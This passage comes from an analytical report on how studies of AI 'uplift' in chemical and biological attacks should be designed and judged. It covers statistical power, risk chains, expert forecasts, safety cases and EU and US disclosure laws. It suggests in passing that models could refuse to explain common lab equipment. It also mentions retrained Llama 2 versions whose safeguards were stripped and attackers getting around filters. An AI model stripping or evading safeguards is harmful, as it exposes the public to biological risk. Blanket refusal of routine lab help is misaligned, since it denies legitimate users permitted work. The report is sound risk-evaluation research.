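A study finds overall uplift only if the model meets all of these criteria. The first two further criteria do little to separate dangerous models from safe ones, since Amazon's model met them in all four types of attack. Any capable chatbot would probably give a technical instruction to most people who asked for one.

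The historical rates also depend on the casualty cutoff. The scenarios aimed for at least 100 casualties, but none of the 89 biological plots in the database had caused that many, so the researchers set the threshold at 4%, based on the four plots with at least ten casualties. Experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average chance of 2.6%, so the model passed. It would have exceeded a threshold based on the historical rate for 100 casualties, which was zero, but would still have been below the separate threshold for releasing a biological agent at all.

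Requiring all these conditions makes false alarms rare but false clearance more likely. If a model's true uplift is exactly 10% of the scale on one measure, random variation will put the estimate below 10% about half the time. If the results for writing and revising plans were independent, the model would reach 10% on both only one time in four, before the significance tests are applied. The chance is somewhat higher in practice, because the two comparisons share some participants and a model can qualify on any of several measures, but the rule will still often miss a model whose true uplift is exactly 10%.

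A result below the line also doesn't show that the true uplift is below it. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20% of the scale, with 45 people using the model and 90 working without it, roughly as in Amazon's study. An observed uplift of 6% would have a 95% interval from about −1% to 13%. Under the framework, this would count as no material uplift, although the true figure could be above 10%.

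The study also has a flaw that could overstate the model's effect. The people who revised their plans with the model had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised its plans with the internet alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. This could cause a false alarm, but it is less likely to hide a danger.

The framework is a reasonable basis for requiring safeguards, as Amazon did after the radiological results. It does not support clearing the model of chemical, biological or nuclear risk, because a result that fails to exceed the threshold does not rule out uplift above it. The same applies to the repeat tests after Amazon's changes. Researchers could fix this by also requiring the upper end of each confidence interval to be below 10% before they clear a model. They could also treat uplift in either writing or revising plans as a reason for safeguards.

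### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a rule-out claim that stays true after other people modify the model. Early studies were poor evidence for or against publishing weights, and the studies on one side tended to make a different error from those on the other.

In 2023, some studies reported that chatbots gave non-scientists dangerous biological information. One was a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, which had no control group, as Gupta and colleagues note. In *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?*, Gopal and colleagues described a hackathon in which people questioned Meta's Llama 2 and a version that others had retrained to remove its safeguards. The original usually refused malicious requests, while the retrained version gave some participants nearly all the key information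 they needed to obtain a dangerous virus.

People who wanted limits on open models cited such studies, and critics replied that the studies were not evidence of increased risk. The hackathon usefully compared a model with safeguards to one without them. It showed that people could strip the safeguards from published weights, but it had no group with only internet access, so it could not show that the weights provided uplift.

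Some defenders argued that weak evidence can still justify temporary rules while researchers run better studies. That is reasonable if the possible harm is severe, but the rules are then justified by the remaining uncertainty, because the existing studies did not measure uplift.

Meta tested whether Llama 3 helped people more than the internet alone. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. The researchers found no significant uplift and judged that releasing the model posed a low risk. In a separate test, 62 Meta employees attempted one hacking exercise with the internet and then another with Llama 3 as well. The uplift was again not significant. Because everyone used Llama 3 second, practice or tiredness could also have affected the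 result.

A null result can make a dangerous model look safe, just as a demonstration without a control group can cause a false alarm. If 5% of people succeed without a model and 15% succeed with it, a trial with 30 people per group will miss the difference about three times in four. Epoch AI's analysis also lists Meta's trial among the text-based studies, which do not measure hands-on skill. A trial at launch also could not measure what people would do with Llama 3 after years of retraining.

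Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate the worst that other people could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes how gpt-oss was trained to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, then compared with other models on automated tests. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had classed as below its High capability level. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do.

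This method suits published weights better than a trial of the model as released, because it accounts for the changes people will make to the model. But the tests measured what the model could do alone, so they could compare its ability with o3's but not show how much either model would help a person.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether o3 was below the threshold, because if OpenAI was wrong about that, a model that does worse than o3 may still provide dangerous uplift. A month earlier, OpenAI had described its previous models as on the cusp of High and said that a small improvement might push a model over the threshold. The comparison with other open models helps judge what gpt-oss added, but it cannot show that the other models were safe. OpenAI's training also shows only what the company could achieve in 2025.

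Other developers disclosed far less. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no public information on whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, which all publish weights, had tested their models for biological risk. The public could not tell whether these developers had found little danger or had not tested for it.

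## Evidence for estimating the size of a risk

A developer can add safeguards to a model without knowing how much harm they will prevent, but anyone estimating the risk needs a figure for that harm. An uplift study supplies only part of the calculation.

### From one step to a whole attack

Risk analysts often divide an attack into steps:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of succeeding at every step × harm from a successful attack

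Suppose an attack has three steps, with success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of completing all three is:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%

Suppose AI provides an uplift ratio of 1.4 on the second step, the figure from Active Site's trial for a typical laboratory task. The success rate at that step rises from 0.1 to 0.14, and the overall rate from 1% to 1.4%. The 95% interval for the ratio, 0.74 to 2.62, gives an overall rate of 0.74% to 2.62%. Over 1,000 attempts, the effect of AI might range from about 3 fewer successes to about 16 more.

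This calculation multiplies the success rates, which is correct only if people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. Suppose two steps each have a success rate of 10%. Then 1% of people complete both if success at each is independent, but 10% do if the same capable people succeed at both. In the second case, AI could double the success rate at the first step by helping less capable people who still fail at the second, and the overall rate would stay at 10%.

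The calculation also assumes that AI does not change how many people try. If an uplift of 1.4 led 50% more people to try, the number of successes would rise by a factor of 2.1.

Finally, the ratio comes from a proxy task and has to transfer to the real one. The interval does not include the uncertainty about whether AI helps as much with a dangerous procedure as with a safe one. The ratio may not even transfer to another step of the same chain. Applied to the first step, for example, a ratio of 2.62 would give an impossible success rate of 131%.

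### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a chain of this kind for individuals who try to start an epidemic. He multiplied six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police
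- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release would cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it did

Righetti then considered a future AI system that raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and that also helped them write satisfactory attack plans. Without new safeguards, the number of capable people would rise 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the newly capable people would not be specialists, and Righetti thinks non-specialists are much less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with PhDs.

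Part of the sevenfold rise comes from an assumption about motivation. Righetti doubled the share of non-specialists who would try, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. Without the doubling, his figures would give an annual chance of about 0.65%. No uplift trial measures this effect on motivation, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

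The effects of success rates and attempts multiply. In Righetti's simulations, the baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. The figure stays below 10,000 if only graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

The 2,000 is the median of the simulations. Multiplying Righetti's 0.15% chance of an epidemic by his estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives a higher figure, 3,750, probably because a few extremely deadly outbreaks pull the average number of deaths well above the median. A reader comparing two risk estimates needs to check that both use the same kind of figure.

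All these numbers are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the annual chance after the AI improvement runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates and arrived at similar medians, but they had read a draft with Righetti's own figures, which may have influenced theirs. Their uncertainty grew along the chain, from about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people to two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

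A larger trial would barely narrow such an estimate. Righetti's interval for the baseline risk spans a factor of 70. Multiplying that risk by Active Site's ratio of 1.4 would give an interval spanning a factor of about 80, assuming the errors are independent. Even a perfect trial would only reduce this to 70. The trial is much more useful for estimating the factor by which AI multiplies the risk, because the other uncertain quantities largely cancel out if AI does not affect them.

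### Large ratios and small changes

Estimating the size of a risk requires the success rates with and without AI, as well as the ratio between them. If the chance of success without AI is one in a million, an uplift ratio of 5 adds only four in a million.

A ratio may also apply to only part of the risk. In the survey that accompanied Active Site's trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. One possible explanation is that novices account for a third of the existing risk, or 0.1%. A fivefold increase would raise the risk from novices to 0.5%, while the 0.2% from experts and laboratory accidents would stay the same.

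Whether a change in risk is small depends on the harm as well as the probability. The increase of 0.4 percentage points looks small beside a fivefold uplift, but if each outbreak killed 100,000 people, it would mean an average of 400 additional deaths a year.

### Cautious bounds that multiply

For a release gate, a developer can reasonably compare the upper end of one confidence interval with a threshold. Applying the same caution to every step of a chain badly distorts a risk estimate. If an analyst doubles each of five success rates to be safe, the result is 32 times too high:

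2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Suppose each true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding its doubled figure. If the errors are independent and lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), the true result has a 5% chance of being more than 4.7 times the central estimate, and less than a one in 8,000 chance of being more than 32 times the estimate. An analyst who wants a cautious estimate should therefore calculate the uncertainty of the whole chain and take an upper bound only at the end.

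Regulators of toxic chemicals faced this problem decades ago. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose an acceptable level of risk for its programme to clean up contaminated land, then issued guidelines for calculating risk that led to much stricter clean-ups than that level required. A presentation published by the Society for Risk Analysis (2020) adds that assessments may differ greatly in how cautious they are, and that a cautious bound alone is a poor basis for many decisions.

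Analysts who overestimate some risks more than others can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the true chance of one kind of attack is 1%, but an analyst doubles the probability of each of five steps and reports 32%. The true chance of another kind is 10%, but a second analyst doubles the probability of only one step and reports 20%. A government that relied on these reports would spend more on preventing the less likely attack.

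According to a National Academies text, some committee members thought the EPA's default assumptions should be both scientifically plausible and conservative, to protect public health when the science is uncertain. This approach is sensible for setting a safety limit, but it is less suitable for an estimate that readers will compare with other risks or weigh against the cost of safeguards, unless the analyst also publishes a central estimate.

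### The Los Alamos pilot

A trial that measures only whether a project succeeds can't show which step AI made easier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that broke a project into daily steps.

The researchers randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Their task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein related to insulin. It took about three days, and each person had two attempts. The first attempts went as follows:

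| Step | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: put new DNA into the bacteria | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Day 2: grow the bacteria and start protein production | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Day 3: prepare a sample for analysis | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| All three days | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

After two attempts, three people with only the internet and four with o1 had completed the work. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for two of the three with only the internet and three of the four with o1.

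The uplift ratio on first attempts was 3, but if o1 made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to o1 about one time in four. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 20, which is far too wide for a risk estimate. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what participants could have done alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on statistical tests at all, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record what participants do at each step, including the number and type of mistakes. They add that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that requires a single answer.

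Their observations support part of this argument. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate alone would not have revealed this. The researchers suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, though this would also affect legitimate users.

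Describing behaviour is a good aim for a study meant to improve safeguards or identify which steps a larger trial should measure. It also suits the early stages of a risk estimate, when analysts are still working out what the steps are. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting participants attempt every step even if they failed the one before, which would give a success rate for each. The rates for later steps would still need adjusting, because they would include people who failed an earlier step and may be less capable than those who would normally get that far.

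The argument fails when a developer has to decide whether a model is above a threshold, because a list of mistakes does not show whether uplift is above or below 10 percentage points. Developers were already making such decisions when the pilot came out. A final risk estimate also needs numbers, even if they have wide intervals.

Two of the pilot's recommendations could mislead risk analysts. The researchers favour tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, if necessary by mislabelling samples or limiting time. This makes uplift easier to see, but the success rates reflect obstacles that a real attacker might not face. The researchers also suggest a rule of thumb for how many participants should have AI. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they recommend about 100, which by their reasoning should be enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of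 the time. But at that success rate, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of recording no successes.

### Expert forecasts

No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die, so analysts often ask experts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

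Experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Few trials could make this comparison, because it involves the combined effect of several policies on a rare event.

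The forecasts about AI were less reliable. Most participants did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet in the institute's later survey, which began after o3's result, the median was still 0.3%. That survey's question was also broader, since it counted outbreaks with fewer deaths but $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain some of the gap. People may also have decided that the test was a poor sign of danger once a model had passed it. An analyst should not assume that experts will raise their risk estimates when the condition they named comes true.

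The later survey could compare some predictions with a known result, because participants forecast the outcome of Active Site's trial. These were the median predictions for completing the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' predictions were much closer to the actual success rates, although the survey was too small to be sure that superforecasters are generally better at such predictions. The median predictions imply an uplift ratio of 2 for superforecasters and 1.3 for virologists. The virologists' ratio was closer to the observed 0.79, but both ratios are within the trial's 95% interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that people overestimated novices' success rates than that they overestimated the uplift ratio.

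Most forecasts of an outbreak changed little after participants learned the trial's results. Of the 65 people who took part again, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable because the trial measured one step of the chain and its interval still included a doubling.

Participants' forecasts also varied widely around the median. Before seeing the trial results, a quarter of participants put the chance of an outbreak at or below 0.005% and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results. Some of the narrowing may have come from people adjusting towards the group, so the narrower range is weak evidence that the remaining uncertainty is small.

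### The uplift model in a safety case

Developers need to estimate the effect of their own safeguards in more detail than a survey can provide. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for a hosted model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Their model treats safeguards as a cost in time. Attackers who have to spend weeks getting around filters have less time left for the attack, or give up. The risk in each situation is:

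*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* is the harm from a success. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

Suppose that getting around the safeguards takes two months. An attacker who is willing to spend three months then has only one month's worth of useful help:

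| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Average | | 1.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 3.7 percentage points to 1.6. With ten attempts a year, that means 0.16 additional successes instead of 0.37. All the remaining uplift comes from the attackers willing to spend 12 months.

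One of the published equations appears to contain a slip. It calculates the risk without AI from the success rates of people with the unprotected model. Using it as written in this example gives an uplift of minus 2.1 points, which would imply that releasing the model reduces risk. The surrounding definitions make clear which success rates belong there.

An uplift trial can help estimate *p*(*t*), but a trial that lasts eight weeks and reports only the final success rate gives only one point on the curve. Researchers can provide more points by recording when each participant succeeds. The experts in the safety case would still have to estimate success after a year, which few trials could measure.

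Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false. They assume, among other things, that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes. If one person shares a way around the safeguards, many attackers can benefit at once, so the attempts are no longer independent. Assuming a fixed number of attempts also conflicts with Righetti's view that people are more likely to try if AI improves their chances.

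The researchers call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and suggest choosing cautious values where the evidence is weak. They also warn that too much caution risks "crying wolf". Cautious inputs suit a safety case, which is meant to show that risk is below a limit. If the estimate is below the limit even with these inputs, the developer can release the AI model. But nobody should quote the same estimate as the expected harm, because it may be the product of several exaggerated inputs.

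### Benchmarks between trials

Any estimate based on a trial soon goes out of date as people move to newer models. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that benchmarks are the best available evidence that researchers can repeat cheaply. It ranks them above theoretical arguments but below well-run laboratory trials. SecureBio estimates that a large trial costs millions of dollars, while a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and a fraction of that to run on a new model.

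The difference in development costs may be smaller. METR puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's trial. SecureBio's stronger argument is that rerunning a benchmark on each new model costs little.

SecureBio acknowledges that the link between benchmark scores and potential harm is poorly understood. It proposes finding "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would search the records of a laboratory trial for points where AI's advice helped or misled participants, then write benchmark questions about them. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend much the same approach.

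Such a benchmark could show which step of the chain to revise in a risk estimate. If new models stop recommending the wrong materials for one procedure, an analyst has reason to raise the estimated success rate for that procedure and leave the others unchanged. The analyst would still have to judge how far to raise it until another trial measured the rate.

### Combining studies with the same flaws

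Since each kind of evidence has gaps, METR advises policymakers to look at all of it together, and SecureBio recommends running many benchmarks instead of one. The advice is sound if the studies have different weaknesses, but combining studies that share a flaw can make a wrong estimate look precise.

Suppose five studies estimate the same uplift, and half the variance in their errors comes from a flaw they all share. Their average is only as informative as 1.7 independent studies, and the average of 100 such studies would still be slightly less informative than two independent ones.

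Studies in this field are likely to share flaws. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found it at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. Later trials are larger, but their participants still know they are in a study and risk nothing by failing. According to METR, many benchmark scores rise and fall together across different subjects, so good results on several may reflect one general improvement. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) found a clear case of false confirmation. Two of six safeguard set-ups passed a test, but both passed because of the same Claude model's refusals.

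If forecasters have revised their forecasts in response to Active Site's trial, an analyst who combines the new forecasts with the trial counts the trial twice. Forecasts made before the trial are safer to combine with it, provided the forecasters were not relying on earlier studies with the same problems as the trial.

Agreement between studies is more convincing when they are likely to be wrong in opposite directions. A trial with inexperienced users may understate what a practised attacker could get from a model, while a test of the model alone may overstate it. If both lead to a similar estimate of risk, a single bias is unlikely to explain the agreement.

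If every study shares a weakness, such as testing paid volunteers instead of determined attackers, analysts can add a separate factor for it to the chain. They might judge that determined attackers would gain one to three times as much from AI as the volunteers do. More trials with volunteers would narrow the estimate of the volunteers' gain, but not this range.

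## Writing the match into rules and evaluation plans

An analyst can account for a study's weaknesses only if the researchers disclose them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules under which large AI developers disclose how they assess catastrophic risks. Only the European rules set a standard for the quality of the tests, and none of the four specifies how much evidence a particular decision needs.

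### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to comply. It lists human uplift studies among the possible test methods and requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

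The code's glossary, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives these terms somewhat different meanings from the ones common in social science:

- **Internal validity** means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of flaws that could undermine them. Developers can show this with, for example, large enough samples, measures of statistical power and blinded grading. The term therefore also covers statistical conclusion validity.
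- **External validity** means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. This definition suits benchmarks better than uplift studies, whose results depend on the participants as well as the model.
- **Reproducibility** means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A trial of a hosted model is hard to reproduce once the developer has withdrawn that version.

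The code's three named standards do not include construct validity. The code also requires methods that are appropriate for the risk, which partly covers it, but a developer could meet all three standards with a precise, repeatable trial of an unrepresentative task.

The code also doesn't specify how much evidence is needed. It mentions "large enough sample sizes" only as an example of how to show internal validity, and gives no number or level of statistical power. A developer could argue that 77 people per group is large enough, which is true for detecting a fivefold uplift but not a doubling.

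The standard varies with the stage of development and, to some extent, with how much depends on the evidence. Quick tests during development do not have to meet the three validity requirements, but the full assessment before a model goes on the market does. Developers must also test their safeguards more thoroughly the more their case for release relies on those safeguards, much as the FDA's guidance considers a model's influence on a decision. The validity requirements are the same whether a developer plans to host a model or publish its weights.

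The code is stricter about the burden of proof. A developer may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate the model's ability. An inconclusive trial alone does not meet that condition.

A model can skip outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. Six months may be acceptable for a hosted model, which the developer can restrict in the meantime, but people could copy published weights throughout that period.

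### Disclosure in California and New York

A California State Assembly committee called the state's SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model. The law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, so a developer could comply by summarising a trial of ten people.

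The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This could still affect how developers use uplift studies, because a developer that presented a tiny trial's null result as proof of safety might struggle to defend that statement as reasonable.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category of AI that includes LLMs. The relevant baseline for information is therefore close to the internet without LLMs. If the control group has an older LLM instead, the study could understate the uplift relative to that baseline.

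New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March brought it into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's text requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and review assessments before deployment. This requirement may lead to fuller explanations, but it does not call for better studies. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, so it could add a standard of evidence later.

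### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law, SB 315. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Neither California nor New York has an equivalent. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement that had been in earlier drafts of their law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

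The auditors check whether developers follow their own published protocols, according to the law firm Akerman, which analysed the bill before the governor signed it. The value of an audit therefore depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer promises in its framework only to evaluate biological risks, an auditor can confirm that a trial of ten people took place. But if it promises 95% power to detect an uplift of 10 percentage points, the auditor can check the calculation and report that ten people were far too few.

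Developers have a reason to promise less, because violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to specify the smallest uplift of concern and the error rates the developer will accept. Auditors would then check the strength of the evidence without having to decide which models are safe.

### Voluntary standards

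Voluntary standards provide some of the detail that the laws lack. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks, based on consultations with 23 experts. Under its checklist, a report should cover:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- what evidence would disprove the developer's conclusions, and whether the developer registered this in advance
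- how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment
- any notable disagreements about what the results mean

STREAM covers how well tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A developer could meet every criterion by honestly reporting a useless benchmark, though readers would be able to see that it was useless. The standard does not formally cover uplift studies, but an appendix offers preliminary guidance on them.

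*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four are the familiar kinds of validity. The fifth covers transparency, repeatability and verification, which matter because only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them with new data. The guidelines recommend that each study specify the people, task, setting and AI system to which its findings apply, and what evidence would be needed to apply them more widely. However, they do not adjust the required strength of evidence to the decision, and they apply the same 0.005 significance level to every novel causal claim.

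A working group announced in August 2026 comes closest to matching evidence to decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI are bringing together evaluators from China, the EU, Britain and the United States (NTI, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*). The group distinguishes tests of a model's capability, tests of its safeguards and uplift studies, and plans to specify what further evidence each needs before it can support a decision. For example, a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test could have detected it and the evaluators got the model to perform at its best.

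The group also plans a reporting template with a field for "intended decision use", and an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. If participants disagree, the exercise should show whether they interpreted the evidence differently, assumed different threats or had different thresholds. Both were still plans at the time of the announcement. The group will not certify evaluations or make release decisions for its members.

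### A matching procedure

A developer can combine these ideas into six steps and complete them before collecting any data. The last column of the table contains additions that do not come from the sources named beside them.

| Step | From published sources | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to start here, and NTI plans a reporting field for it. | Record how the developer will release the model and whose ability matters. |
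| 2. State the claim the decision needs | McCaslin and colleagues want reports to specify which results would rule a capability in or out. | Require a rule-out claim to clear a model, and an estimate with its uncertainty to describe a risk. |
| 3. Fix the smallest uplift that matters and the tolerable error rates | Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. | Calculate the power from the costs of the two errors, so that it varies with the decision. |
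| 4. List the threats and their direction of bias | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a catalogue of threats. | Record whether each threat makes uplift look too large or too small, and plan to measure the most serious. |
| 5. Decide what each result will trigger | The European Commission's code requires developers to describe in advance what safeguards each level of risk calls for. | Include inconclusive results and failed trials. |
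| 6. Set an expiry date | The same code requires developers to list foreseeable conditions under which their justification for release would no longer hold. | Add a calendar date in case nobody notices that conditions have changed. |

The third step involves some arithmetic. Let *q* be the probability, before the trial, that the model provides dangerous uplift. Let *L* be the highest probability at which the developer would still release it, and *α* the significance level. A null result is strong enough to permit release if:

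1 − power ≤ (1 − *α*) × [*L* ÷ (1 − *L*)] ÷ [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)]

Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, and the smallest uplift that matters is 10 percentage points. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model provides an uplift of that size and a 70% chance that it provides none. The developer uses a 5% significance level.

| Decision | Limit *L* | Power needed | People per group |
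|---|---|---|---|
| Release a hosted model | 10% | 75% | About 125 |
| Publish the weights | 1% | 98% | About 275 |

The same model and task therefore call for a trial more than twice as large if the developer plans to publish the weights.

The fourth step can increase these numbers. If 10% of the control group secretly uses AI, the group's success rate will rise to 6%, and a true uplift of 10 points will look like 9. Researchers who expect this need about 160 people per group for the hosted model and 360 for published weights.

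For the fifth step, the developer might decide to release the model without extra safeguards if the whole confidence interval is below 10 points, and to add safeguards if the interval includes 10. It should also decide what would make the trial a failure. For example, it could decide that if more than a fifth of the control group use AI, the trial provides no evidence of safety, whatever the result.

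An expiry date for a hosted model might be six months after the trial, or earlier if users find a much better way to use it. When the date arrives, the developer must retest the model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. None of these would work for published weights, so the developer needs a lower limit on acceptable uplift from the start.

### Which flaws matter for which decision

The next table applies the fourth step to all six decisions. A flaw is disqualifying if the study cannot support the decision while the flaw remains. It is tolerable if the developer can measure it, allow for it or fill the gap with other evidence. It is harmless if correcting it would not weaken the case for the decision.

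The marks depend on how the developer wants to use the study. For the two release decisions, it wants to use a finding of little uplift to clear the model. For switching on safeguards, it wants a reason to act. For building safeguards, it wants to forecast when a model will cross a threshold. The marks are judgements based on the likely direction and size of each bias and do not come from any of the standards.

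| Flaw | Release a hosted model | Switch on safeguards | Publish the weights | Characterise risk | Set a threshold | Start building safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few participants | Disqualifying: could miss a large uplift | Harmless: doubt is reason enough | Disqualifying: could miss a large uplift | Tolerable: the estimate can include the full interval | Tolerable: researchers can combine studies | Tolerable: a rough trend is enough |
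| Control participants secretly use AI | Disqualifying: hides uplift | Harmless: true uplift is probably larger | Disqualifying: hides uplift | Tolerable: if the extent of cheating is known | Tolerable: if the extent of cheating is known | Harmless: success with AI still shows the trend |
| The control group loses motivation | Harmless: true uplift is probably smaller | Tolerable: a false alarm is reversible | Harmless: true uplift is probably smaller | Tolerable: if researchers measured effort | Tolerable: if researchers measured effort | Harmless: success with AI still shows the trend |
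| Tasks omit plausible routes to harm | Tolerable: other tests can cover them | Harmless: one dangerous route is enough | Disqualifying: attackers have years to find them | Disqualifying: for an estimate of total risk | Tolerable: each route can have its own threshold | Tolerable: automated tests can track other routes |
| Participants use AI less skilfully than attackers would | Tolerable: the developer can retest | Harmless: attackers would gain more | Disqualifying: users will keep improving | Tolerable: analysts can add a range for skill | Tolerable: the threshold can include a margin | Tolerable: the developer can start earlier |
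| The study tested an older model | Disqualifying: if the new model is more capable | Harmless: the new model probably helps more | Disqualifying: if the new model is more capable | Tolerable: analysts can widen the interval | Harmless: thresholds cover many models | Harmless: older models are part of the trend |
| Safeguards were on during the trial | Tolerable: if participants tried to get past them | Harmless: the unprotected model would help more | Disqualifying: users can remove them | Harmless: for the risk of the protected product | Disqualifying: refusals hide the model's ability | Disqualifying: refusals hide the trend |
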